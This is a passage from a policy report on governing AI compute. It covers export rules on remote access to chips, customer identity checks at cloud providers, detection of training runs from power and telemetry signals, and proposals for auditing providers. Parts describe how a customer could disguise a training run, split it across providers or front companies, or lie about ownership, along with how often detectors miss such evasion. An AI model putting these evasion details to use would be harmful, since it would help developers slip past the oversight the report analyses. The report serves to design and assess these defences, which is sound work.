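The location of a company's headquarters can also be disputed. Chinese founders might move their company to Singapore, sell mostly to Americans and keep their engineers in Beijing. If the company is really headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent, it would seem to fall outside the remote-access rule. If the Singapore office is only an address, the data centre should treat the company as Chinese, but it may not be able to tell whether that is the case.

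### Would small customers have to answer ownership questions?

How these checks work depends on how officials add up the compute. The bureau's summary refers to data centres that supply significant amounts to "companies" in the listed countries, but its more detailed explanation refers to access for "an entity". The two wordings could lead to very different checks.

If the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer together with its parent and subsidiaries, a data centre can focus its checks on customers who rent hundreds of chips. It would also have to look for groups of smaller customers that secretly share an owner, but most small companies would have few questions to answer.

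If the threshold applies to all covered customers together, 100 Chinese start-ups renting eight H100s each would exceed it. An operator with 100,000 H100s would need to ensure that fewer than 1% of them served such companies, so it would have reason to ask every business customer, however little it rents, where its headquarters are and who owns it. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address how compute is added up in their comments on the rule.

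Resellers could pass these questions on to small customers. The rule covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are. A two-person company renting one chip from the reseller might have to answer an ownership question from a data centre it has never dealt with.

Many customers probably won't be asked such questions. A data centre with fewer than 760 H100s and no links to other sites can't cross the threshold. A student renting a chip as an individual has no headquarters or parent company to ask about. The rule also probably won't change anything for customers of data centres in the United States.

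A large foreign provider might reasonably ask small businesses to state their headquarters and ultimate parent company, and request documents only from large or suspicious customers. This would be much less intrusive than asking everyone for a passport, but a dishonest customer can easily lie on a form.

### Costs, delays and enforcement

The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but its timetable already creates problems. The bureau made it public on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, only 29 days before existing data centres must have a licence. A pending application may not be enough to meet that deadline.

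A data centre might therefore delay a new contract with a Chinese customer, or add a clause that lets it end the contract if officials refuse the licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to review their contracts as well as their customer checks. It also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past remote-access deals contestable, which leaves operators unsure about business they have already done.

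Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, whoever the buyer's cloud customers are, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian university buying a few advanced chips for itself could therefore face a delay that the local branch of an American company avoids.

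Checking a large customer's ownership should cost little compared with the rental. The most expensive bank reviews in the Fenergo survey cost about $4,500. A customer renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour would pay about $13 million a year, so a review at that price would add about 0.03%. For someone renting one H100 for a week, the same review would cost about 13 times as much as the rental.

The total cost could still be considerable if providers checked everyone. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime. They expect much lower costs for compute because there are far fewer customers to check. That reasoning doesn't hold for large data centres abroad if the remote-access threshold applies to all covered customers together.

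Such rules also need a regulator that can catch violations. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce American banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and banks largely ignored it. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Egan and Heim fear that compute checks could start the same way, because providers understand the technology better than officials do. They recommend a new unit within the Commerce Department and rewards for employees who report violations.

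Enforcing the remote-access rule will be even harder, because the data centres are abroad and inspectors may need the host government's cooperation. The bureau plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip controls. These measures could also punish honest companies in those countries.

Another objection is that the rule depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese company that designs medicines may need a licence, while a Swiss company with harmful plans may not. The embargoed countries also include some, such as Haiti, that are not rivals in AI. Officials can approve harmless projects case by case, but applicants still have to wait and explain themselves.

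The location of a company's headquarters is a more reasonable criterion if the aim is to limit what a rival state can do. The bureau lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its concerns, and a government may be able to pressure companies on its territory to help with such activities. The location is of very little use for identifying misuse by criminals or small groups.

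### Microsoft's call for checks in the United States

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft again called for the US government to require cloud providers to know their AI customers. Egan and Heim had cited its similar 2023 proposal in support of their scheme. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in *AI safety can't wait* (2026) that AI was advancing faster than society's ability to keep people safe. He wants Congress to pass a bipartisan AI safety law in the first half of 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

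The accompanying policy paper, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), calls for "risk-based" checks. Providers would identify anyone who obtains "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk capabilities, and find out who ultimately controls that access. They would watch for signs of a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verifying owners, keeping records and sharing information, so that abusers can't choose the country with the weakest checks.

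News reports describe the plan more broadly. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) describes screening clients who develop AI software on American cloud services and reporting questionable behaviour. Those clients could include a student who fine-tunes a small model. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) describes a duty to know the customers "who are accessing AI models", which could include almost anyone who uses a model through the cloud.

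Microsoft's wording is narrower, but its executive summary doesn't give a number for "frontier-scale". The checks would affect very few companies if the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP and many more if it were 760 H100s, but no ordinary users in either case. The table compares the plan with the two other systems.

| | Egan and Heim | Remote-access rule | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Total compute similar to GPT-4's | More than 12 million TPP | "Frontier-scale compute" or access to high-risk capabilities |
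| Customers | Any country | China, other embargoed countries and Macau | Any country |
| Data centres | Run by US providers | Outside the United States | Run by US providers, with similar rules abroad |
| Main duty | Verify customers, keep records and report high-risk ones | Check ownership and obtain a licence | Verify customers, monitor use and keep records |
| Status | Proposal | In force | Proposal |

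A law along these lines could cover the American data centres that the remote-access rule leaves out. Members of Congress are already concerned about what US cloud companies sell to Chinese customers. In a press release of 18 November (*Moolenaar*, 2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, opposed Microsoft selling AI to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Identity checks alone would not stop such a sale, because Microsoft knows who ByteDance is. Congress would also have to decide which customers cloud companies must refuse.

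Microsoft has a commercial interest in how the law turns out. Mandatory checks would apply to its competitors too, and a company of its size can afford them more easily than a small provider. Egan and Heim welcomed Microsoft's support in 2023 but recommended that the government use outside experts so that the industry would not write its own rules. The NSTAC committee, whose report Microsoft staff had helped to write, doubted the value of checking every foreign customer. Microsoft's position is still compatible with that doubt, because it proposes checking those who pose a higher risk.

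According to The News International, Smith also argued that customer checks could add protection against the misuse of open-weight models, since many users rent cloud servers to run them. This would work for a company that rents thousands of chips to develop a new model from an open one, but not for a small group that only wants to run one. GLM-5 has about 750 billion total parameters, and 16 H100s have enough memory to hold them at 8 bits each. That many chips is about 2% of the remote-access threshold, and any sensible definition of "frontier-scale" would leave such a customer unchecked. Microsoft's separate trigger for high-risk capabilities could apply when a company hosts the model and controls access to it, but a customer who installs the model on a rented server can use those capabilities without anyone's permission.

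## Can a cloud provider recognise a large training run without reading its customer's data?

A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer could have done, because it bills for the chips. It can less easily tell whether the customer trained a model, ran one for millions of users or simulated the weather. These jobs produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, which the provider can measure without opening the customer's files. But a customer can disguise the patterns at some cost, or divide a run among providers so that none of them sees all of it.

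### What the provider already sees

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several more. Providers bill by the number and type of chips each customer rents and the hours of use, so they record all three. They also measure power use and the traffic between servers to keep the data centre running. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. They don't normally look at a customer's code, training data or settings.

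A customer can hardly falsify the billing data. The customer can change the power and traffic patterns by running the work differently, but this will probably slow the work down.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level. The chips would exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A popular chatbot also needs many chips, but it receives requests and sends back answers all day.

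### How many operations could the customer have done?

The billing data are enough for an estimate of the customer's total computation:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. Setting it to 100% gives an upper bound. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 5.184 million seconds. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each chip, the bound is:

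20,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 1.00 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This just reaches the main American threshold for training runs. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the customer would have done about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, a provider that doesn't know which format the customer uses has to double the bound to be safe.

The bound is most useful for ruling customers out. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a year can do at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The provider can conclude from the bill alone that this company did not carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP run on its chips.

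For customers above the bound, the provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. Power use also helps, although it doesn't rise in exact proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues call all these methods compute accounting.

Even an exact total of the compute a customer used doesn't show what they used it for. One large training run, ten small ones and a year of running a chatbot can all use the same amount. The provider therefore also needs to recognise the type of work, a task researchers call workload classification.

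### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues want providers to secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules. The table separates what they thought providers could do in 2024 from what still needed research.

| Role | Feasible in 2024 | Needed more work |
|---|---|---|
| Securing infrastructure | Stopping most opportunistic attackers | Stopping expert attackers, such as state hackers |
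| Keeping records | Storing identity, billing and usage data | Sharing records between providers confidentially |
| Verifying activities | Checking identities, estimating compute and probably recognising large training runs | Recognising disguised runs and checking which code or data a customer used |
| Enforcing rules | Cutting off an account | Blocking one particular model |

Verification goes further than record keeping because the provider must compare the information it stores with other evidence. For example, if a customer declares that it is training several small models but the power and traffic patterns look like one enormous run, the provider would ask for an explanation and could refer the case to a regulator. The provider could also refuse to start a very large job until the customer shows that it has notified the government.

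The evidence for workload classification was weak at the time. Software trained on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent company to the government.

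### Can hardware signals distinguish training from other work?

Training and inference use a chip differently. Only training includes a backward pass, followed by an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. During training on a large cluster, the chips compute intensively, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

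Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect these differences using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained their detector to recognise them.

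In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip to measure its electric current without having to trust the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 AI models and 25 other programs, and 680 recordings of disguised training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record the work that the operator had declared, such as running a language model, and then flagged anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of training or of disguises.

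Installing a probe on every chip in a large data centre would be hard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore looked for the rhythmic pattern of training in the power supply of a whole building. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they tested the method on simulated data.

| Study | Ordinary work | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|
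| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% correct, 3.1% false alarms | 43% to 87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% correct | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected, 1% false alarms | As few as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's results are the most relevant to a cloud provider watching its own customers. The provider usually controls the software that reads the chip, so a customer can't easily forge the readings. The detector did worst on disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of it worked. On the other unfamiliar disguises, it was right 95.2% of the time on average. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because large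 runs always use many chips.

Outside probes and meters suit a regulator who doesn't trust the data centre's operator, but the regulator still has to trust the monitor's reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of these recordings, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly on an idle chip, which a regulator would notice. The monitor missed hidden training when the recordings included training by mistake, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. Running a known training job as a test exposed some of these missed detections but not all.

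As with identity checks, a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A provider could ignore most of these by acting only when thousands of connected chips triggered alarms together, but nobody has yet shown how well this would work.

Disguising a training run also slows it down or increases the compute it needs. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The best disguise against the building's power meter didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation. In small experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that the model needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a run that normally costs $140 million, the disguised version would cost roughly $270 million to $510 million.

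There is little evidence that these methods work for the largest training runs. The real measurements cover between one and eight chips at a time, and Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters. Data centres also run other work with a regular rhythm, which can cause false alarms when power use is monitored. Sastry and colleagues recommend pilot studies before governments rely on such methods, and compare these studies to the joint experiment that showed whether seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

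*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and inference may also fade. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating attempts takes 8 of every 14 operations if the developer discards three of every four attempts, so more than half of the training computation would look like inference.

### Proving facts about a run while hiding its content

Hardware signals can suggest that a customer is training a model, but they can't show which data went into it or whether the developer ran a required safety test. A customer could prove these facts by revealing everything, but few companies would agree to that. Researchers are working on ways of proving them that reveal less.

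**Trusted hardware** keeps a customer's code and data in a sealed part of the chip, where even the owner of the machine can't read them. The chip can also sign a statement about the code it ran. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel processors have this feature. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer could use this hardware to prove that a model got a certain score on a test, or that training did not include a certain dataset. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this kind of proof in commercial use.

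*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using signed receipts to prove that a large training run did not happen. Suppose a data centre's chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and receipts for chatbot use account for 95% of that capacity. The unexplained 5% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little to hide a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The receipts would have to count chip time as well as operations, because chips rarely run at full speed and the unused capacity would otherwise look like hidden work.

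**Signed logs** record a model's state during training. From time to time, each chip saves its part of the weights, or a short hash of them, and signs the record. The developer can't later invent a different history without contradicting the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible and one to five years away. A log of hashes takes up little space but proves nothing about the data until someone compares it with the full training records.

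**Spot checks** make that comparison. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and commits to the records, for example by publishing hashes of them. An inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training between two saved points and checks that the result matches. If a share *p* of the intervals is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is:

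1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the intervals in a training history are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run with 10,000 intervals, those checks would repeat 0.6% of the training, at a cost of about $840,000 for a $140 million run. But if only one interval is false, 60 checks have just a 0.6% chance of finding it. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a largely invented history but miss one small change, such as a brief period of training on forbidden data.

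A developer might also invent a training history that passes the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that compute accounting makes this harder. If the declared run accounts for nearly all the available compute, the developer has little left to produce a convincing fake.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combined spot checks with quick tests of how the model behaves at different stages. The method added little work to training runs for models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5 has. *OVIG* (2026) instead uses a similar idea to let a model's owner check a company hired to train it. A committee repeats randomly chosen parts of the training, and the company gets paid only if every repeated part matches within a set margin.

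| Method | What it can prove | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | That a chip ran certain code or a model passed a certain test | Suitable chips and new software, perhaps with slower training | Chips on sale, but proofs not fully validated by 2024 |
| Signed logs | Which weights a chip held at a given time | Changes to chips or their software, plus storage | One to five years away in 2025 |
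| Spot checks | That the sampled parts of a run match its records | Storing saved models and repeating the sample | Tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |

Spot checks reveal more than the other methods because whoever repeats the training needs the model and the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests using a data centre that both sides trust. The regulator's staff would then see only the result, but the developer would still have to give its most valuable files to someone else.

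### A run divided among five providers

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among five providers:

10²⁶ ÷ 5 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each provider would see about 6,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. This is a large order, but its total compute is only a fifth of the main American threshold. If the law requires providers to report customers who exceed that threshold, none of the five providers would have to file a report.

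Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a run is difficult because few providers can supply compute on this scale. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share of a next-generation run below it. However, a developer could keep each share of a 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run below the American threshold by dividing it between just two providers.

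Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers report large jobs to a central body, which would identify each customer by a code instead of a name. To detect a training run split into several jobs, the body would add up each customer's jobs, whether they ran at the same time or one after another. It would also look for jobs that exchange a lot of data, since they may be parts of the same run.

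Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of about 10²⁴ FLOP or more to find the pieces of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A 10²⁴ FLOP job would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour per chip. They would also flag customers whose chips could train a leading model within three or four years. By that standard, renting about 2,700 H100s could trigger an inspection on the first day. These checks would not affect a student, but they would cover many companies far below the legal threshold.

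Seferis and Fist support their proposal by reasoning through scenarios and have not tested it on real records. The proposal also relies on providers knowing who their customers are, because a developer using five front companies could receive five different codes. The data traffic might still reveal that the companies are connected, unless the parts of the run exchange very little data.

Sharing the records can also harm honest customers. A competitor can infer from the dates and size of a training run when a new model is coming and how ambitious it is. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because so few companies rent this much compute that they might be identifiable from the numbers alone. Heim and colleagues add that exchanging customer data between competing providers could break competition law.

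Sending the reports to a regulator would avoid giving competitors direct access, but foreign customers may not trust the regulator's government either. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A short report with a customer code, dates, number of chips and volume of data still seems reasonable for orders worth tens of millions of dollars, because it would close such a large gap, but the case is weaker for jobs that cost $1.4 million.

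### Distant sites and private clusters

Dividing a training run between sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Newer methods let sites train separately for a while before combining their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A provider could look for regular exchanges with the same outside addresses, but infrequent exchanges are harder to recognise.

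These methods also weaken another control, a cap on network speed inside the data centre. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a working prototype that lets chips run finished models but stops them exchanging data fast enough for ordinary large-scale training. If the cap made large training runs impossible, the provider would not need to recognise them. But if training needs less communication, the cap has to be lower, and it could start to slow legitimate work.

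Spreading a training run over many small sites is still inefficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates developers who buy their own chips and keep every site too small to require registration. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger run would also produce a model no better than a well-organised run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site. These estimates suggest that having to split a run across sites is a weak barrier at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a strong one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, at least until the methods improve.

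A cloud provider can't monitor a training run if the developer owns the chips or uses a single large private data centre, where the developer would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences for operators. President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report any cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, but it is no longer in force. Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chip sales and examining companies' accounts. A power meter outside the building would also help, because the operator couldn't change its readings.

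### Would the monitoring stay limited to large customers?

Monitoring more people seems to be the remedy for many of these gaps. Regulators can lower the size at which providers report a job to catch divided runs, and register smaller clusters to catch small sites. Rahman describes a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would monitor training from 10²² FLOP and register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $14,000, which many university researchers could afford.

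Heim and colleagues say their plan for targeted monitoring is for the largest customers, but they also suggest that monitoring smaller amounts of compute could reveal worrying trends, for instance in particular regions. They consider other triggers for scrutiny, such as the type of training data, the design of a model and the way a company uses its customers' voices or images. Each could be sensible on its own, but together they would give providers reasons to examine much more than large training runs.

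A provider that had installed a detector like Rahman and Tajdari's for its 100 largest customers could extend it to every customer at little cost. The readings they used are free to collect, and their detector worked on a laptop's graphics chip as well as on data-centre hardware. They included consumer chips only to test the method.

More detailed measurements could also reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct the design and weights of AI models. Users' text has leaked in a related way, through the pattern in which some models route words to different parts of the network. A law could therefore limit how often a monitor takes measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the measurements, and the power-meter method needs only two readings a second. The monitor could also analyse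 the readings on site, delete them and pass on only the result.

The US Constitution may protect the content of a customer's work more strongly than it protects usage figures. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government can probably require providers to report objective figures, such as processing power and training time, but that forcing them to open encrypted customer data could be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Lu also argues that making providers write software to break the encryption would probably violate the First Amendment, because courts can treat writing code as speech. Courts could disagree with these arguments.

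Customers can strengthen this protection by keeping their own encryption keys and using trusted hardware that the provider's staff can't look into, both of which Microsoft and Amazon offer. This keeps the code and data private, but the provider can still measure power use and count chip-hours. Lu criticises the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal because it depended on what a model could do. A provider might have had to look at a customer's data to determine that, but it can apply a compute threshold using the bill.

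If the Constitution allows the government to collect usage figures, it probably won't stop officials from collecting them for smaller and smaller jobs, so ordinary law would have to set that limit. Congress could fix the minimum size of a monitored job in a statute, so that lowering it would require a new vote. It could also forbid providers to use the data for other purposes, such as marketing or unrelated police investigations, and require a warrant for anything beyond the usage figures. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would not receive most customers' records. Regulators could also publish the number of customers monitored each year and the size of the smallest monitored job, so that outsiders would notice if monitoring began to expand.

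## Can security standards and audits of cloud providers replace checks on their customers?

Many opponents of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal wanted the government to judge cloud providers by how well they prevent abuse, instead of making them identify every foreign customer. The proposal offered a version of this by letting a provider with an approved programme for deterring abuse apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

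### The exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security called this an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Its draft would have required a provider to:

- draw up a list of "red flags" suited to its services, such as unusual activity on an account or a complaint from a victim
- look for these signs
- respond to them, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or telling the police
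- update the list as attackers change their methods
- get approval from its board or a senior manager, train staff and supervise resellers

Suppose the student in Nairobi opens a free trial, and two days later the server starts trying thousands of passwords on a hospital's login page. The provider would suspend the server and contact the student, whose account might have been stolen. If the server did nothing unusual, the student might never have to show a passport.

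The Secretary of Commerce would have decided each application after consulting the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence. The criteria included how well the programme handled red flags, whether the provider voluntarily gave forensic evidence to the police, and whether it shared threat information with other providers. The Secretary could have exempted a whole company, one type of account or one foreign reseller. Even exempt providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

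### Why companies didn't trust it

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition liked the idea of an exemption but expected it to be more work than the identity checks. The draft set no deadline for a decision and didn't specify how good a programme had to be. One of its example red flags was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can notice only if it collects such evidence. Providers could probably have left that example out, but the draft didn't guarantee this.

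Commerce could also revoke an exemption at any time, with no appeal. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that a provider without identity checks would then suddenly be breaking the rule. They expected cautious companies to build the checks even while exempt.

The legal text was inconsistent too. One paragraph released exempt providers from Commerce's compliance assessments, while another left those assessments off the list.

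The exemption gave honest customers less protection in one respect. Providers that ran identity checks had to plan for legitimate customers who failed them, but a deterrence programme didn't have to include such a plan. A customer suspended by mistake would have depended on the provider's goodwill.

### What the critics wanted instead

NSTAC, the advisory committee that doubted the value of identity checks, wanted companies and officials to agree on best practices before Commerce imposed any identity rule. Commerce could then use those practices to decide which companies to exempt. The committee also recommended a national strategy, a joint group to analyse attacks as they happen, more intelligence-sharing with allies, and trials of technology for sharing data privately. ITIF supported this broader approach.

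The US Chamber of Commerce went further and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind the identity checks (Voci 2024). It wanted any provider that met published benchmarks to receive an exemption. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would have to explain refusals in writing, hear appeals and give providers at least two years after a decision to build identity checks.

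If the checks were kept, the Chamber wanted to limit them to customers from "countries of concern", or at least to exempt customers from allied countries. This would spare many honest people, but hackers who can pass for Americans can also pose as customers from an exempt country such as Canada.

The Institute for Security and Technology asked Commerce to make deterrence programmes the default. It also wanted the deadline for identity checks paused while a provider made a serious attempt to build such a programme.

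| | NSTAC | US Chamber of Commerce | Institute for Security and Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main proposal | Agree on best practices first | Exempt every provider that meets clear benchmarks | Make deterrence programmes the default and form a consortium |
| Government's role | Lead a strategy and work with companies on live cases | Write benchmarks with industry | Exchange tips with the consortium without joining it |
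| Help for small providers | Find ways to fund better practices | Set lighter rules by size, product and risk | Share tools and advice |

These positions are less independent than they look, because cloud companies helped write the NSTAC report, belong to the Chamber and made up most of the Institute's working group. Microsoft also paid for part of the Institute's study. The cloud companies would all save money without the identity checks, although that doesn't make their criticism of the draft wrong.

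### Watching accounts instead of passports

Large providers already do much of what a deterrence programme would require. According to NSTAC, some compare a new customer's postal address, telephone number and IP address, and may refuse the account if they don't match. Some give new customers little compute at first and raise the limit as they build trust. Software trained on past cases of abuse can score each account, using signs such as payment history, unusual patterns of use and complaints from outsiders.

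Other measures don't require providers to judge the customer. For example, providers may block port 25, a channel that servers use to send email, unless a customer asks to use it. This stops a hijacked server from sending spam without inconveniencing most customers.

Account monitoring can still be intrusive. Kelly and Saade report that a provider may ask a suspicious-looking customer to turn off a VPN, and that some ask the customer to show an identity document on camera. Their best practices would ban prepaid cards and cryptocurrency unless the payment goes through an accredited company that runs its own financial KYC checks. A dissident who rents a server under a false name may use a VPN and an anonymous payment, just as a fraudster would. Monitoring therefore spares most customers an identity check but makes one more likely for people who protect their privacy.

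### The consortium

Attackers often use several companies' services at once. In an example from NSTAC, an attacker emails malware to a victim, and no single company can see the whole attack. The web host can see how the attacker paid, the domain registrar has the contact details for the web address, and the internet provider can see when the victim's computer connected to the attacker's server.

Kelly and Saade's consortium would let American cloud providers of every size combine such clues. Reputable foreign providers and security firms would join later. Kelly and Saade advise against admitting government agencies, because the public might see the consortium as a surveillance programme and courts might treat its members as agents of the government. The plan starts with informal exchanges of tips, continues with technical trials and ends with a shared detection system.

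That system would use federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays in many places:

1. A central body sends every provider the same detection model.
2. Each provider trains its copy on its own records of abuse.
3. Each provider returns the changes to the model's parameters but keeps the records.
4. The central body combines the changes and sends out an improved model.

The changes can still reveal something about the records, so providers could encrypt them or add random noise, although noise can make the model less accurate. A dishonest member could also send false changes that train the model to miss certain attacks. The members would first have to agree on a common format for recording abuse.

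### Does watching behaviour reduce abuse?

Nobody has shown that joint detection reduces misuse across cloud providers as a whole. Kelly and Saade cite a study in which organisations that trained a detector together got better at detecting malicious web addresses, by 8% to 15% on average and by up to 27% in some cases. If those are relative gains, an organisation that caught 40 of every 100 malicious addresses before would typically catch 43 to 46 afterwards. The study measured detection, so it doesn't show whether attackers gave up or moved to another company.

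NSTAC called its preferred practices significant, but it relied on what companies told it and received no rigorous study comparing the options. The critics therefore had no better evidence for their alternative than Commerce had for identity checks.

One advantage of monitoring behaviour over checking identity is that behaviour is harder to fake. A hacker can borrow a passport for a few dollars, but can't use a server to attack a hospital without sending traffic to it. Providers can also measure their own results, for example by comparing the number of complaints before and after a change, although other factors, such as a new type of attack, could affect those numbers too.

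### Security standards for data centres

Security standards mostly deal with intruders and employees who misuse their access, whereas deterrence programmes deal with what customers do. For a data centre that holds a leading AI model, the most serious danger is that someone copies the weights.

Most large cloud companies hold general security certificates. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on safeguards such as limits on who can open customers' files. FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for the cloud services it buys, sets more specific requirements. Its High level is meant for data whose loss could do severe harm. These schemes address ordinary break-ins, careless staff and insider abuse, but their designers did not have model weights in mind.

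FedRAMP draws on a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards agency. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust the safeguards for particular uses, including chatbots, AI agents and the development of AI models. The overlays would help organisations protect their AI systems from theft and tampering.

Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND designed a scale specifically for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five levels describe the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

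| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. With a scale like this, a regulator can ask much more of a data centre that holds a leading model than of one that hosts student projects. Based on Heim and colleagues' 2024 assessment, cloud providers would be at about level 2.

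The US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have let approved operators import large numbers of advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment if their data centres met strict conditions, including cybersecurity requirements based on FedRAMP High. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It was meant to prevent both chip smuggling and the theft of weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule.

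### A secure data centre can have a malicious customer

None of these safeguards stops a paying customer from misusing the computers they rent. Suppose a gang rents 16 H100s in a data centre with excellent security, installs GLM-5 and uses it to write fraudulent emails. The guards and encryption protect the gang's files as well as everyone else's. If the gang uses trusted hardware, even the provider's staff can't read what the model writes. Better security can therefore make this kind of misuse harder to detect.

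Stolen accounts are different because the thief is an intruder. A provider can require a second proof of identity at login, such as a security key, and examine unused accounts that suddenly become active.

To deal with malicious paying customers, a rule would have to add duties about how providers treat their customers.

| Abuser | Do security standards help? | Added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker stealing weights | Yes | None needed, if the standard is strict enough |
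| Thief using someone's account | Yes | Watch for sudden changes in use |
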